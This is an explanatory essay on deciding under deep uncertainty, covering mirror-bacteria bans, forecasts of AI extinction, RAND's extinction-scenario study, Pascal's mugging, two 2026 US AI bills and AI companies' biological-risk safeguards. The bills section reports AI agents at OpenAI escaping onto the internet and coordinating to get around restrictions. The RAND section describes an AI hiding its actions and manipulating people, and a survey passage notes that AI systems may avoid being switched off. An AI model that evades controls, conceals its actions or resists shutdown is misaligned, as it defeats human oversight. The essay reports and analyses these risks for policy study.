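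A benefit of 10 is probably too high for mirror bacteria, because most of the promised gains come from mirror molecules, which chemists can make in other ways. If a ban on the bacteria alone still brought a benefit of 9, whether or not the bacteria were dangerous, allowing them would add only 1 when they were harmless. Expected value would then favour the ban once the chance of catastrophe exceeded about 0.1%, rather than about 1%. Under maximin and minimax regret, this narrow ban would also beat a ban on the whole field.

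The size of the loss matters just as much. Esvelt told Ornes that the future of humanity is not worth risking for "any small fraction of the economy". If the loss were a million instead of 1,000, the threshold would fall from about 1% to about 0.001%. Someone who cannot tell a 1% danger from a 0.001% one would then need another way to decide how seriously to take it.

### Degrees of possibility

Maximin and minimax regret don't use probabilities, but they still require a list of possible situations. Both rules favour the ban if the list includes the catastrophe, however far-fetched, and allow the work if it doesn't. The decision therefore depends on a yes-or-no judgement about whether the catastrophe is possible, and Adamala and colleagues disagree with their critics on that judgement.

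Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, replace this yes-or-no judgement with a number from 0 to 1, called the degree of membership. A situation with a membership of 0 is impossible, and a higher number means there is a stronger case for including it on the list. Unlike probabilities, memberships do not have to add up to 1. Someone could give "mirror bacteria are harmless" a membership of 1 and "mirror bacteria are catastrophic" a membership of 0.3. If new experiments made a catastrophe harder to dismiss, the second number could rise while the first stayed the same.

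Their version of minimax regret multiplies the regret in each situation by its membership. Let h be the membership of the harmless case and c that of the catastrophic one. The largest weighted regret is then 1,000 × c for allowing the work and 10 × h for banning it, so the rule favours the ban when

c ÷ h > 0.01.

If h is 1 and c is 0.05, the weighted regrets are 50 for allowing the work and 10 for the ban, so the rule favors the ban. If c is only 0.005, they are 5 and 10, so the rule allows the work, and a remote possibility no longer decides the outcome just by being listed.

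Dominitz and Manski also weight the payoffs by membership and add them up, as in an expected-value calculation. In this example the two methods always agree, and they switch at the same point as expected value would if the two probabilities were in the same ratio as h and c. Decision-makers must still judge whether the danger is above or below about 1%, though the number now measures membership instead of probability. Nobody yet knows whether people can judge memberships more easily than probabilities. Dominitz and Manski plan to study this with real decision-makers.

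The results can also depend on how people divide up the possibilities. Suppose they replace the single catastrophe with three, in which mirror bacteria destroy human health, crops or ocean life. Each has a membership of 0.004 and a loss of 1,000, and the harmless case has a membership of 1. Adding the weighted payoffs for allowing the work gives

10 − 4 − 4 − 4 = −2,

which favours the ban. Weighted minimax regret considers only the largest regret, which is 4 for allowing the work and 10 for the ban, so it allows the work. If people instead listed one general catastrophe with a membership of 0.004, both methods would allow it. With probabilities, splitting an event leaves its total chance the same. Memberships have no such constraint, so two people with the same beliefs could reach different decisions because one wrote a longer list.

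Weighting works badly with maximin. Here, weighted maximin would choose the ban for any c above zero, even one in a billion. Adding the same amount to every payoff can make the problem worse. If everyone started with a welfare of 2,000, allowing the work would lead to 2,010 or 1,000, and the ban would lead to 2,000. Including an impossible situation, with a membership of 0, would then make the two options tie, because its weighted welfare is 0 under both, which is lower than any other. Dominitz and Manski therefore set weighted maximin aside.

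They also allow for a "residual state", a catch-all for whatever nobody has thought of. Since nobody can describe it, they do not assign a payoff to each option in it. They set limits on how much better one option could be than the other. Suppose the named catastrophe has a membership of 0.005, so that weighted minimax regret would allow the work. Suppose also that the residual state has a membership of 0.03, and that in it the ban would be better than allowing the work by anything from 0 to 500. The weighted regret from allowing the work could then be as high as

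0.03 × 500 = 15,

which is more than the 10 for the ban, so the rule now favours the ban. Adding up the weighted payoffs gives no definite answer, because allowing the work is ahead by 5 among the named situations and the residual state could reduce that lead by anything from 0 to 15.

This is a way of expressing the precautionary principle. It assumes that most surprises are unpleasant, an assumption Dominitz and Manski take from the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin. Zhu would dispute this for mirror biology, since he also expects unforeseen benefits. If allowing the work could also turn out up to 500 better than the ban in the residual state, the largest weighted regret would be 15 for both options, and the unknown would give no reason to prefer either.

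### When a ban does not stop others

The calculations so far assume that a ban would work. Church argues that a moratorium is something "only the good guys are going to sign up for". If others are certain to make mirror bacteria anyway, a country that bans them suffers the same loss of 1,000 in a catastrophe and misses the benefit of 10 if they are harmless. Expected value then favours allowing the work at any chance of catastrophe below 100%. So does minimax regret, because the country could never regret having allowed it. Maximin ranks the two choices equally, because the worst outcome is −1,000 either way. Hansson's test of alternative causes leads to a similar conclusion, since the ban would not change the danger.

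Usually, nobody knows what others will do. Let r be the chance that someone else makes mirror bacteria despite the ban. Expected value then favours the ban when p is greater than

10 ÷ (10 + 1,000 × (1 − r)).

| Chance that others go ahead despite the ban | Chance of catastrophe above which the ban is better |
|---|---|
| 0% | about 1% |
| 50% | about 2% |
| 90% | about 9% |
| 99% | 50% |

Even a ban with only a 50% chance of stopping others is worth having if the danger is above about 2%. Under the rules that don't use probabilities, the results change much more abruptly. Maximin rates a ban and no ban equally as soon as others might go ahead, because the worst outcome is then −1,000 either way. Minimax regret still favours the ban as long as others might hold back, because allowing the work could then cause a catastrophe that the ban would have prevented. With graded membership, the ban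 is the better choice if the case in which it prevents a catastrophe has more than a hundredth of the membership of the harmless case.

These calculations leave out the effect of a country's own research on what others can do. Such an effect is likely for mirror bacteria, because the first team to succeed would show others how to make them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that continued progress could lower the cost and so allow more people to try. Suppose a country could contain its own mirror bacteria perfectly, but publishing its methods raised the chance of a release by someone else from 20% to 60%. Allowing the work would then add an expected loss of 400 if mirror bacteria are catastrophic. Perfect containment at home would therefore hardly weaken the case for a ban, which would still be the better choice whenever p was above about 2.4%.

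A ban is also most likely to hold now, while making mirror bacteria would take years and hundreds of millions of dollars and no known group is trying. If they ever became cheap to make, r could rise towards the values at the bottom of the table. Adamala and colleagues therefore want governments to consider legal limits and monitoring purchases of the chemical building blocks for mirror DNA and RNA. Church prefers tracking to a moratorium, and wants governments to require a record of all the DNA that laboratories synthesise. Such records could also cover privately funded laboratories, which the American policy does not yet stop from creating mirror organisms.

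## Forecasts of human extinction from AI

Many people have published estimates of p(doom), AI researchers' term for the probability that artificial intelligence will be catastrophic. Those who fear a catastrophe usually worry either that someone might use a very capable AI system to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure, or that people might lose control of a system whose goals conflict with theirs.

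Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists some of the estimates of the chance of AI doom circulating in September 2026. Elon Musk has said about 20%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei 10% to 25%, and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy 99.99%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, gave 10% to 20% but told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess". The estimates cover different events, because "doom" means extinction to some of these people and the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control to others.

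### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, brought together 169 people to try to produce better estimates. About half were "superforecasters", who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests to predict world events months or a few years ahead. Most of the others were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change.

The participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists, joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. The organisers could reward accuracy on questions that would have answers within a few years. They could not wait until 2100 to pay people for forecasts of extinction, so they rewarded participants for predicting what others in the tournament would say. This gave participants a reason to think carefully, but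 it rewarded them for knowing other people's opinions rather than for predicting the future accurately.

The median forecasts for the period up to 2100 were:

| Event | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| Humans become extinct from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The specialists thought extinction from AI was about eight times more likely than the superforecasters did. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views, even though participants had four months to argue and a financial incentive to share their best arguments. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their opinions when nobody can soon prove them wrong. A more charitable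 explanation is that many participants already knew the main arguments, so hearing them again gave them little reason to change their minds.

A smaller follow-up project brought together people from the two ends of the debate. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap of about twenty percentage points by only about one. The two groups were much closer on the chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, which the concerned group put at about 40% and the sceptical group at about 30%. Much of their disagreement about this century therefore concerned how soon AI would become powerful enough to be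 dangerous.

### Surveys and panels since the tournament

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Most of the researchers invited did not reply, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject than the rest.

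In *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about the reasons behind such numbers. Their answers fell into two groups, which treated AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they might not be able to control. More than three quarters agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only about a fifth had heard of the main argument for fearing AI systems, "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

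In 2025, the organisers of the 2022 tournament also started a panel of more than 300 experts who regularly answer questions about AI. Its early questions were mostly about what AI would be able to do and how it would affect the economy. People can check these answers much sooner than forecasts of extinction.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four AI results below all came sooner than most participants expected. The percentages are the probabilities each group had given to each result.

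| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists' probabilities were between two and four times as high on each question. If the four questions were independent, multiplying these ratios would show that the evidence favours the specialists' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four measured the same rapid improvement in language models, so the correct ratio may be closer to that of a single question, about 3 to 1.

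The specialists were less accurate about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The specialists may have expected new technology in general to advance quickly, which was right for AI and wrong for hydrogen. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual participants in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended current trends, although combining their forecasts improved accuracy.

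The organisers had hoped these results would show whose estimates of extinction to trust, but they found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-range questions and beliefs about the long-range risks. The failure to foresee AI's progress is a good reason to doubt forecasts that assumed slow progress, but faster progress doesn't show that AI will kill everyone.

Researchers know little about how accurate forecasts are over several decades. Luke Muehlhauser's review of past attempts, *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), found that most predictions were too vague to score and seldom came with probabilities. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023) were able to score forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting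 which borders would change, where accuracy also declined faster over time. Both subjects were chosen because they change slowly and had a long history to learn from, whereas extinction from AI has no precedent.

Waiting until 2100 will not show which group forecast better either. If AI has caused human extinction by then, nobody will be alive to compare the forecasts. If it has not, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a probability of 99.62% and the specialists 97%, a ratio of only about 1.03, which would be very weak evidence in favour of the superforecasters.

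### The RAND study

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND asked how AI could kill everyone rather than how likely it was to do so. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They excluded disasters that left a few thousand survivors, because the survivors might rebuild the population.

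**Nuclear weapons.** The team concluded that an AI system that launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would probably not cause extinction. People are too spread out for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to make all farmland radioactive. Even fires in the areas with the most fuel would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did.

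**Pathogens.** The team considered this a plausible extinction threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would still leave

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000 survivors.

A pandemic would have to kill about 99.99994% of people to leave fewer than 5,000 alive. The team thought that a combination of engineered pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, and that AI might spread the pathogens around the world quickly. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off once the pandemic began. The AI system would have to infect them or kill them in some other way.

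**Geoengineering.** Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, could leave nowhere cool enough to live. Carbon dioxide alone would not, because people could move towards the poles. To cause extinction this way, an AI system would have to arrange the production of these gases without international monitors stopping it.

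Vermeer's team found that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the necessary weapons or factories, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating as society collapsed. The team thought extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about but could not rule it out, partly because developers might unintentionally create a system with all four.

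"We could not rule it out" means no more than "it is possible" under the definition of a possible threat used so far. It is more informative after a serious search for a refutation, as in the inquiry into mirror bacteria and RAND's study. RAND's search also identified specific mechanisms, engineered pathogens and powerful greenhouse gases. These make the means of extinction plausible, but they don't make it probable that an AI system would acquire or use them.

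The search also covered only three known kinds of threat. A very capable system might find a fourth that people have overlooked, just as the designers of Castle Bravo overlooked a reaction in their own bomb. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction* argues that an AI system that had already taken control of the world would be in no hurry, and could order some people to kill others or to make weapons for it. Isolated survivors would be much less of an obstacle to such a system. But this argument assumes that people have already lost control, and whether they would is the more uncertain question.

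Vermeer rejects shutting AI down as a precaution, arguing that this makes sense only for people who care little about AI's benefits. But people who value the benefits highly could still support a shutdown if they thought extinction likely enough, and RAND's team did not estimate how likely it was. Vermeer also recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, limiting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving monitoring for pandemics, all of which would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone.

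### Whether governments should use the estimates

Two computer scientists at Princeton, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), argue in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* that governments should not rely on such numbers at all. They consider three ways to obtain a probability:

- **From past cases.** An insurer can count car crashes, but no earlier event resembles extinction by AI closely enough to supply a frequency.
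- **From theory.** Astronomers can calculate where an asteroid will go, but no accepted theory predicts what advanced AI systems will do.
- **From judgement.** Forecasters can state how likely something seems to them, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a feeling expressed as a number.

Superforecasters rely on judgement too, but they have a record of success. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this record comes from ordinary events and says little about very rare ones. The usual scoring methods barely punish errors about small probabilities. One method squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is p and someone says q, the average extra penalty is

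(q − p)².

Forecasting 60% when the true probability is 50% worsens a forecaster's score by 0.01 on average. Forecasting 1% when the true probability is 1 in 10,000 worsens it by only about 0.0001, although the forecast is a hundred times too high. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent score and still exaggerate every remote danger.

The way people are asked can also change their answers greatly. The tournament's organisers asked members of the public to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%, while those who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples of rare events, gave a median of 1 in 15 million. Experts' answers may vary less with the way they are asked, but nobody can check them against a known frequency.

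Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that an unexplained probability estimate is not such a reason. For example, they say that banning companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download would definitely burden some people to prevent a speculative harm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend policies that make society more resilient and remain useful under different views of the future, much like the plans that robust decision making is meant to find.

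One reply is that people who refuse to state a probability still act on one. Suppose that a safeguard costs society as much as the loss of 1,000 lives. If eight billion people are at risk, a government that rejects the safeguard because of its cost is behaving as if it would reduce the chance of extinction by less than

1,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000, or 1 in 8 million.

A critic can fairly ask how the government knows that. In early 2024, the blogger Scott Alexander defended giving probabilities for unique events. He argued that a number expresses a belief more clearly than a word such as "unlikely", and that giving one does not imply the speaker knows a lot.

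Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a 3% forecast of human extinction from AI should not by itself justify an expensive restriction, because an equally careful group estimated 0.38% and neither group can show that the other is wrong. But the danger isn't necessarily small just because the forecasts are unreliable. Under this deep uncertainty, governments can still compare what different measures cost and ask which would be worth having across most of the range of estimates.

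### Price and the Challenger launch

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a potential disaster is, the less likely it needs to be for people to take it seriously. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of extinction from AI as fearmongering and a distraction from present harms. Hospitals and courts take account of which error is worse. Emergency doctors investigate many chest pains that turn out to be harmless, because missing a heart attack can be fatal. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting innocent people. Since wrongly dismissing an extinction threat could lead to everyone's death, Price places the heavier burden of proof on those who would dismiss it.

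His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather had stiffened the O-rings, rubber seals in its booster rockets. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the boosters, had predicted this danger and spent hours the night before the launch arguing for a delay. NASA officials objected, one saying he was "appalled" by the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

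NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 launches, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that its engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The shuttles flew 135 times and two were destroyed, so the engineers were much closer. Price points out that the engineers' figures were also expert judgements rather than counted frequencies. He argues that people have to work with such rough estimates when they cannot avoid a choice.

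He wants AI to meet a standard at least as strict as that of commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is 38,000 times higher. The comparison is crude because one figure applies to a single flight and the other to most of a century, but changing the period would not close a gap of that size. Even a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction would mean 800 expected deaths among people now alive.

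The Challenger example supports listening to people who warn about AI more than it supports stopping AI. The shuttle's engineers had designed the part they were worried about and had seen damaged seals from earlier flights. AI researchers have studied the systems they build, but not the more powerful ones that many of them fear. Price accepts this difference. Halting AI for years could also delay medical and scientific advances, whereas Thiokol's engineers only wanted to wait for warmer weather. As with Pearl Harbor, people remember the Challenger warnings because the disaster happened.

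### Pascal's mugging

If a bigger disaster always justifies worrying about a smaller probability, someone can demand anything by describing a big enough disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Nick Bostrom (2009) turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway. In return, he promises to use magical powers to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks the chance that this is true is only 1 in 10 quadrillion. But the expected gain is

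1,000 quadrillion × 1/(10 quadrillion) = 100 happy days,

which is worth more than the money in his wallet. If Pascal lowers the probability, the mugger can raise the offer.

The same calculation works with losses. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) estimated that at least 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future if it stays habitable for another billion years. Reducing the chance of extinction by only one in 100 million would then save

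10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 100 million lives

on average. Someone who accepts this sum should choose that tiny reduction over a programme certain to save 99 million people, even though the reduction will almost certainly make no difference. Philosophers have proposed three main ways to respond.

Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people may treat a small enough probability as zero. They live only once, he says, so they need not care what would happen on average over an enormous number of lives. His own threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day.

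Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and small risks can add up. Suppose a government ignores every risk below one in a million, and companies take five million separate risks, each with a 1 in 2 million chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 92%. The government could judge the risks together, but it would need a rule for which ones to group.

**Limit how much any outcome can be worth.** If value has an upper limit, the mugger cannot keep raising his offer. Suppose that saving n lives is worth

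10¹⁰ × n ÷ (n + 10¹⁰).

Saving one life is then worth about 1, but no number of lives can be worth more than 10 billion. A chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion is therefore never worth more than a millionth of a life, so paying the mugger isn't worthwhile. The drawback is that, when the numbers are large, this formula ranks saving a trillion people for certain above a 99% chance of saving a quadrillion, although the second option would save almost a thousand times as many on average.

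One response is to accept the result, as Hayden Wilkinson does in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). "Fanaticism" here is the view that even a tiny chance of a good outcome is better than a modest good that is certain, provided the outcome is good enough. Wilkinson admits that this is hard to believe, since it can favour research with a minute chance of creating vast numbers of happy lives over saving someone from malaria. But he argues that the alternatives are worse. If total value has an upper limit, for example, what people should do today may depend on how much happiness there was in ancient Egypt, because past happiness changes how close the total is to the limit. That seems strange, since nothing anyone does now can affect the ancient Egyptians.

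In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2024) argue that every theory has to pay a price of this kind. They imagine someone with one more year to live who is offered a series of swaps. Each swap multiplies the number of years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999. The first replaces one certain year with a 99.9% chance of ten years, which looks like a good bargain, and every later swap is on the same terms. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a chance of

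0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻²²

of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and will almost certainly die at once.

Someone who thinks each swap is an improvement, and that a series of improvements must leave them better off, has to prefer the final gamble to the certain year. Beckstead and Thomas call such a person reckless. Someone who stops swapping at some point is timid, because they refuse to give up a thousandth of their chance for a prize ten times as large, or for any larger prize. Both Monton's threshold and a limit on value lead to timidity. The only alternative is to deny that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C must be better than A. That would leave people without a consistent ranking of their choices.

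### Whether the AI estimates are small enough

Price thinks Pascal's mugging is irrelevant to the debate about AI, because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. The published figures support him. Even the sceptical group in the follow-up to the tournament put the probability at 0.12%, which is 12 times Buffon's threshold and trillions of times Monton's. People routinely buy insurance against less likely dangers.

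But a decision depends on how much a measure would change the risk. Suppose that a law removed one thousandth of the superforecasters' 0.38%. It would save

0.0038 × 0.001 × 8,000,000,000 ≈ 30,000 lives

on average, counting only people now alive. That could justify a costly law without any appeal to astronomical numbers. Now suppose that one person's donation lowered the risk by one in a trillion. It would save less than a hundredth of a life among people now alive, but 10,000 lives if Bostrom's future generations counted. The argument for the donation depends on a tiny probability and an enormous value, so it does face Pascal's mugging.

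A sceptic persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor who suspects, but isn't sure, that the true risk is far lower than any published figure has to average over the possibilities. With a 90% chance that the risk is one in a billion and a 10% chance that it is 0.38%, the average is about 0.038%. Nearly all of that comes from the chance that the lower figure is wrong, as with argument failure in the collider debate. The sceptic would need to be almost certain that the forecasters are wrong for the average to fall to the range where Pascal's mugging begins.

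### Two bills from autumn 2026

American legislators have proposed laws against extreme dangers from AI without waiting for agreement on how likely those dangers are. In September 2026, a coalition of campaign groups asked the Senate for binding safety standards because advanced AI presented "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), gave no figure for either risk. Two bills proposed that autumn would respond to such risks in very different ways.

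| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a restriction | A system has a listed trait that "could lead to" superintelligence | A model fails government standards or presents a serious and immediate danger |
| Main restriction | A permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI until a new department has set rules | Government testing inside companies, with power to block a model |
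| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison; the "corporate death penalty" for companies | Civil penalties, and liability for unintended harm to third parties |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the first bill in September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, cites recent incidents, including one disclosed in July in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. This is good evidence that companies can lose control of the systems they already have, but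 much weaker evidence about the later steps to extinction, such as RAND's requirement that a system be able to keep going without people.

The bill would ban much more than superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine, the bill lists six "precursor" traits and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of them. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Because the bill's sponsors say that today's models can automate such research, Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw AI already in use.

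The words "could lead to" turn an argument from mere possibility into a legal test. The sponsors can argue that a ban has to apply before anyone builds a superintelligence, because it might leave nobody able to correct the mistake. But the test would also ban many systems that would never have become dangerous, and prevent whatever good they might have done.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a draft on 2 December. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy says companies should have to show "they've done their homework" before powerful systems go into wide use. Government evaluators would test models before companies released them or used them internally, and the commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably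 dangerous.

The draft also covers AI that speeds up its own development. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that a body in the Commerce Department could require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set limits and maintain meaningful human oversight, which could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. Unlike the ban, this would let officials adjust the limits as they learned more, though they might learn too late. Emergency powers to halt a model would apply almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. A test might also miss a dangerous ability.

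The dispute between superforecasters and specialists matters much more for the ban than for the SAFE AI Act. Suppose that the ban would halve the chance of extinction by 2100 but delay benefits worth 50 million lives. Suppose also that the SAFE AI Act would cut the chance by a tenth and delay benefits worth one million lives. Among eight billion people, the lives saved on average would be:

| | If the risk is 0.38% | If the risk is 3% | Cost in lives |
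|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 15 million | 120 million | 50 million |
| SAFE AI Act | 3 million | 24 million | 1 million |

With these invented figures, the SAFE AI Act is worth its cost on both estimates, but the ban is worth its cost only on the specialists'. If the Act cut the risk by only a hundredth, it would not be worth its cost on the lower estimate either. Counting future generations would favour the ban on either estimate, but supporters would then have to defend the huge numbers that make Pascal's mugging possible.

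Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described the ban as unlikely to pass in a Congress controlled by Republicans. Democrats are due to take control in January 2027, and Casar has said that a narrower bill against AI that builds better AI should be a priority and might attract Republican votes. The SAFE AI Act already has one Republican sponsor, Maloy.

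## AI safeguards triggered by a biological risk that cannot be ruled out

While Congress debates how to respond to AI dangers that nobody can measure, some AI companies already follow their own rules. Their policies include triggers, which are conditions set in advance that require stronger safeguards once a model meets them. The most important trigger so far is met when a company can no longer rule out that a model would substantially help someone make a biological weapon.

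Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July, with safeguards against a biological risk that neither company could rule out. Neither had shown that its model was dangerous. They were responding to a plausible threat rather than a probable one, and Anthropic says it is concerned about biology because of the risk's "high consequences and increasing plausibility".

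### The burden of proof

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities in AI models. Under the May 2025 version, a model reached the weapons threshold if it could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An undergraduate degree in science or engineering counted as a basic STEM background. Anthropic could release a model with ordinary protections only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. Otherwise it had to use stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

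A scientist who claims that AI helps novices make dangerous organisms has to show that the effect is real. Anthropic's policy instead requires the company to add safeguards unless it can show that the effect is too small to matter. The policy puts the burden of proof on whoever would dismiss the danger, as Price wanted. When the evidence is too weak to meet either standard, the same results can lead a journal to report no proven effect and a company to switch on its safeguards.

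### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had judged that ordinary protections were enough for its earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, because it was far enough below the threshold for stronger protections, although it had improved on tasks related to biological weapons. The company then decided to prepare ASL-3 protections for its next leading model, whether or not tests showed that the model needed them. It wanted them ready early and expected to need practice in running them.

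According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 clearly outscored Sonnet 3.7 on tests that stand in for parts of weapons work. Experts who probed the model also found its behaviour more concerning, and some outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model of the same generation, improved less and did not approach the threshold, so not every new model triggered the safeguards.

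These tests left open whether someone with basic training could get much further towards a weapon with Opus 4 than without it. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

The main new protection was a set of filters, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also widened its monitoring for misuse and paid outsiders to report weaknesses in the filters. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the filters.

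Anthropic acknowledged that the filters might sometimes block legitimate questions and would add moderately to its computing costs, but gave no figure for either. Vetted organisations could receive exemptions. Even an accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones, because attackers are so rare. Suppose one biology request in a million comes from an attacker, and a filter blocks 95% of those and 1% of the rest. Out of 100 million requests, it would block 95 dangerous ones and about a million harmless ones, a ratio of more than 10,000 harmless requests to each dangerous one. Such a filter could still be worth having if an attack would be terrible enough, but most of the people it blocked would be students, doctors and biologists.

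### ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, rates a model's biological capability as High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT agent system card* that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this but would treat it as High as a precaution. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted in the blog post *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, said it was the first model the company had treated as High for biological risk.

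AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* reports that the agent performed much like earlier models, such as o3, on OpenAI's tests, so a large rise in scores does not explain the decision. OpenAI may have thought that the earlier models were already close to the threshold, or that the same knowledge was more dangerous in a system that could use a computer.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse more requests about research that could be used for good or harm, and added filters and monitors that run all the time. According to Fortune (2025), its systems also flag suspicious requests for experts to review. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised the decision in its *Risky Business* as an example for the industry.

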